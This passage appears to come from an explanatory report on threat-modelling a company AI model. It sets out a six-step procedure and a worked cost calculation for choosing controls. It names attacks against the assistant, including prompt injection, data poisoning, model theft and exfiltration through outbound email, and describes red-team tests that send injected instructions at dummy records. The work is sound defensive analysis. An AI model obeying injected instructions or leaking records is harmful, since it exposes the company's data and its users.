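Few of the available methods have been tested with the people who would use them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues screened 337 papers and found eight suitable descriptions of threat-modelling methods for AI, only one of which reported a usability study. Their own results suggest that searching systematically for threats is worthwhile. After reading the analysis, a developer at the company whose system they studied said they would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services without it.

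### A combined procedure for the company assistant

The company could combine the methods in six steps:

1. List the threats. The team follows each data flow, answers OWASP's questions and names the likely attackers. This adds the stolen password and malicious links to the original four threats.
2. Screen the list with a coarse matrix, after merging entries that describe the same problem. The team keeps prompt injection, poisoning and theft for closer study. Flooding needs no attack tree, because request limits deal with most of it.
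3. Draw the attack paths for the most harmful goals and mark the shared steps. Outbound email is one. A stolen staff account is another, since it can lead to a leak, poisoned data or a stolen model.
4. Test the steps that matter most to the decision. The team sends repeated injected instructions aimed at dummy records, checks whether employees approve suspicious emails, and tries to get a record out by every other exit.
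5. Compare sets of controls across all the goals, using the test results where possible.
6. Report the remaining risks on a matrix, with a range, a date and a responsible person for each.

The fifth step can change the earlier choice of controls. Suppose poisoning would cost $2 million and model theft would cost $500,000, and each has a 2% chance of happening this year through a stolen staff account. Together they add $50,000 to the expected loss, all of which preventing password theft would remove. With the approval rule in place, password protection is then worth about $54,000 instead of $4,000, so it replaces request limits as the best second purchase.

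The team should repeat the affected steps whenever the assistant gains a tool or permission, or moves to a new model version. The quarterly fine-tuning round is a convenient time for a review, but if the assistant gains a new way to send data out, the team should review it without waiting for that round.
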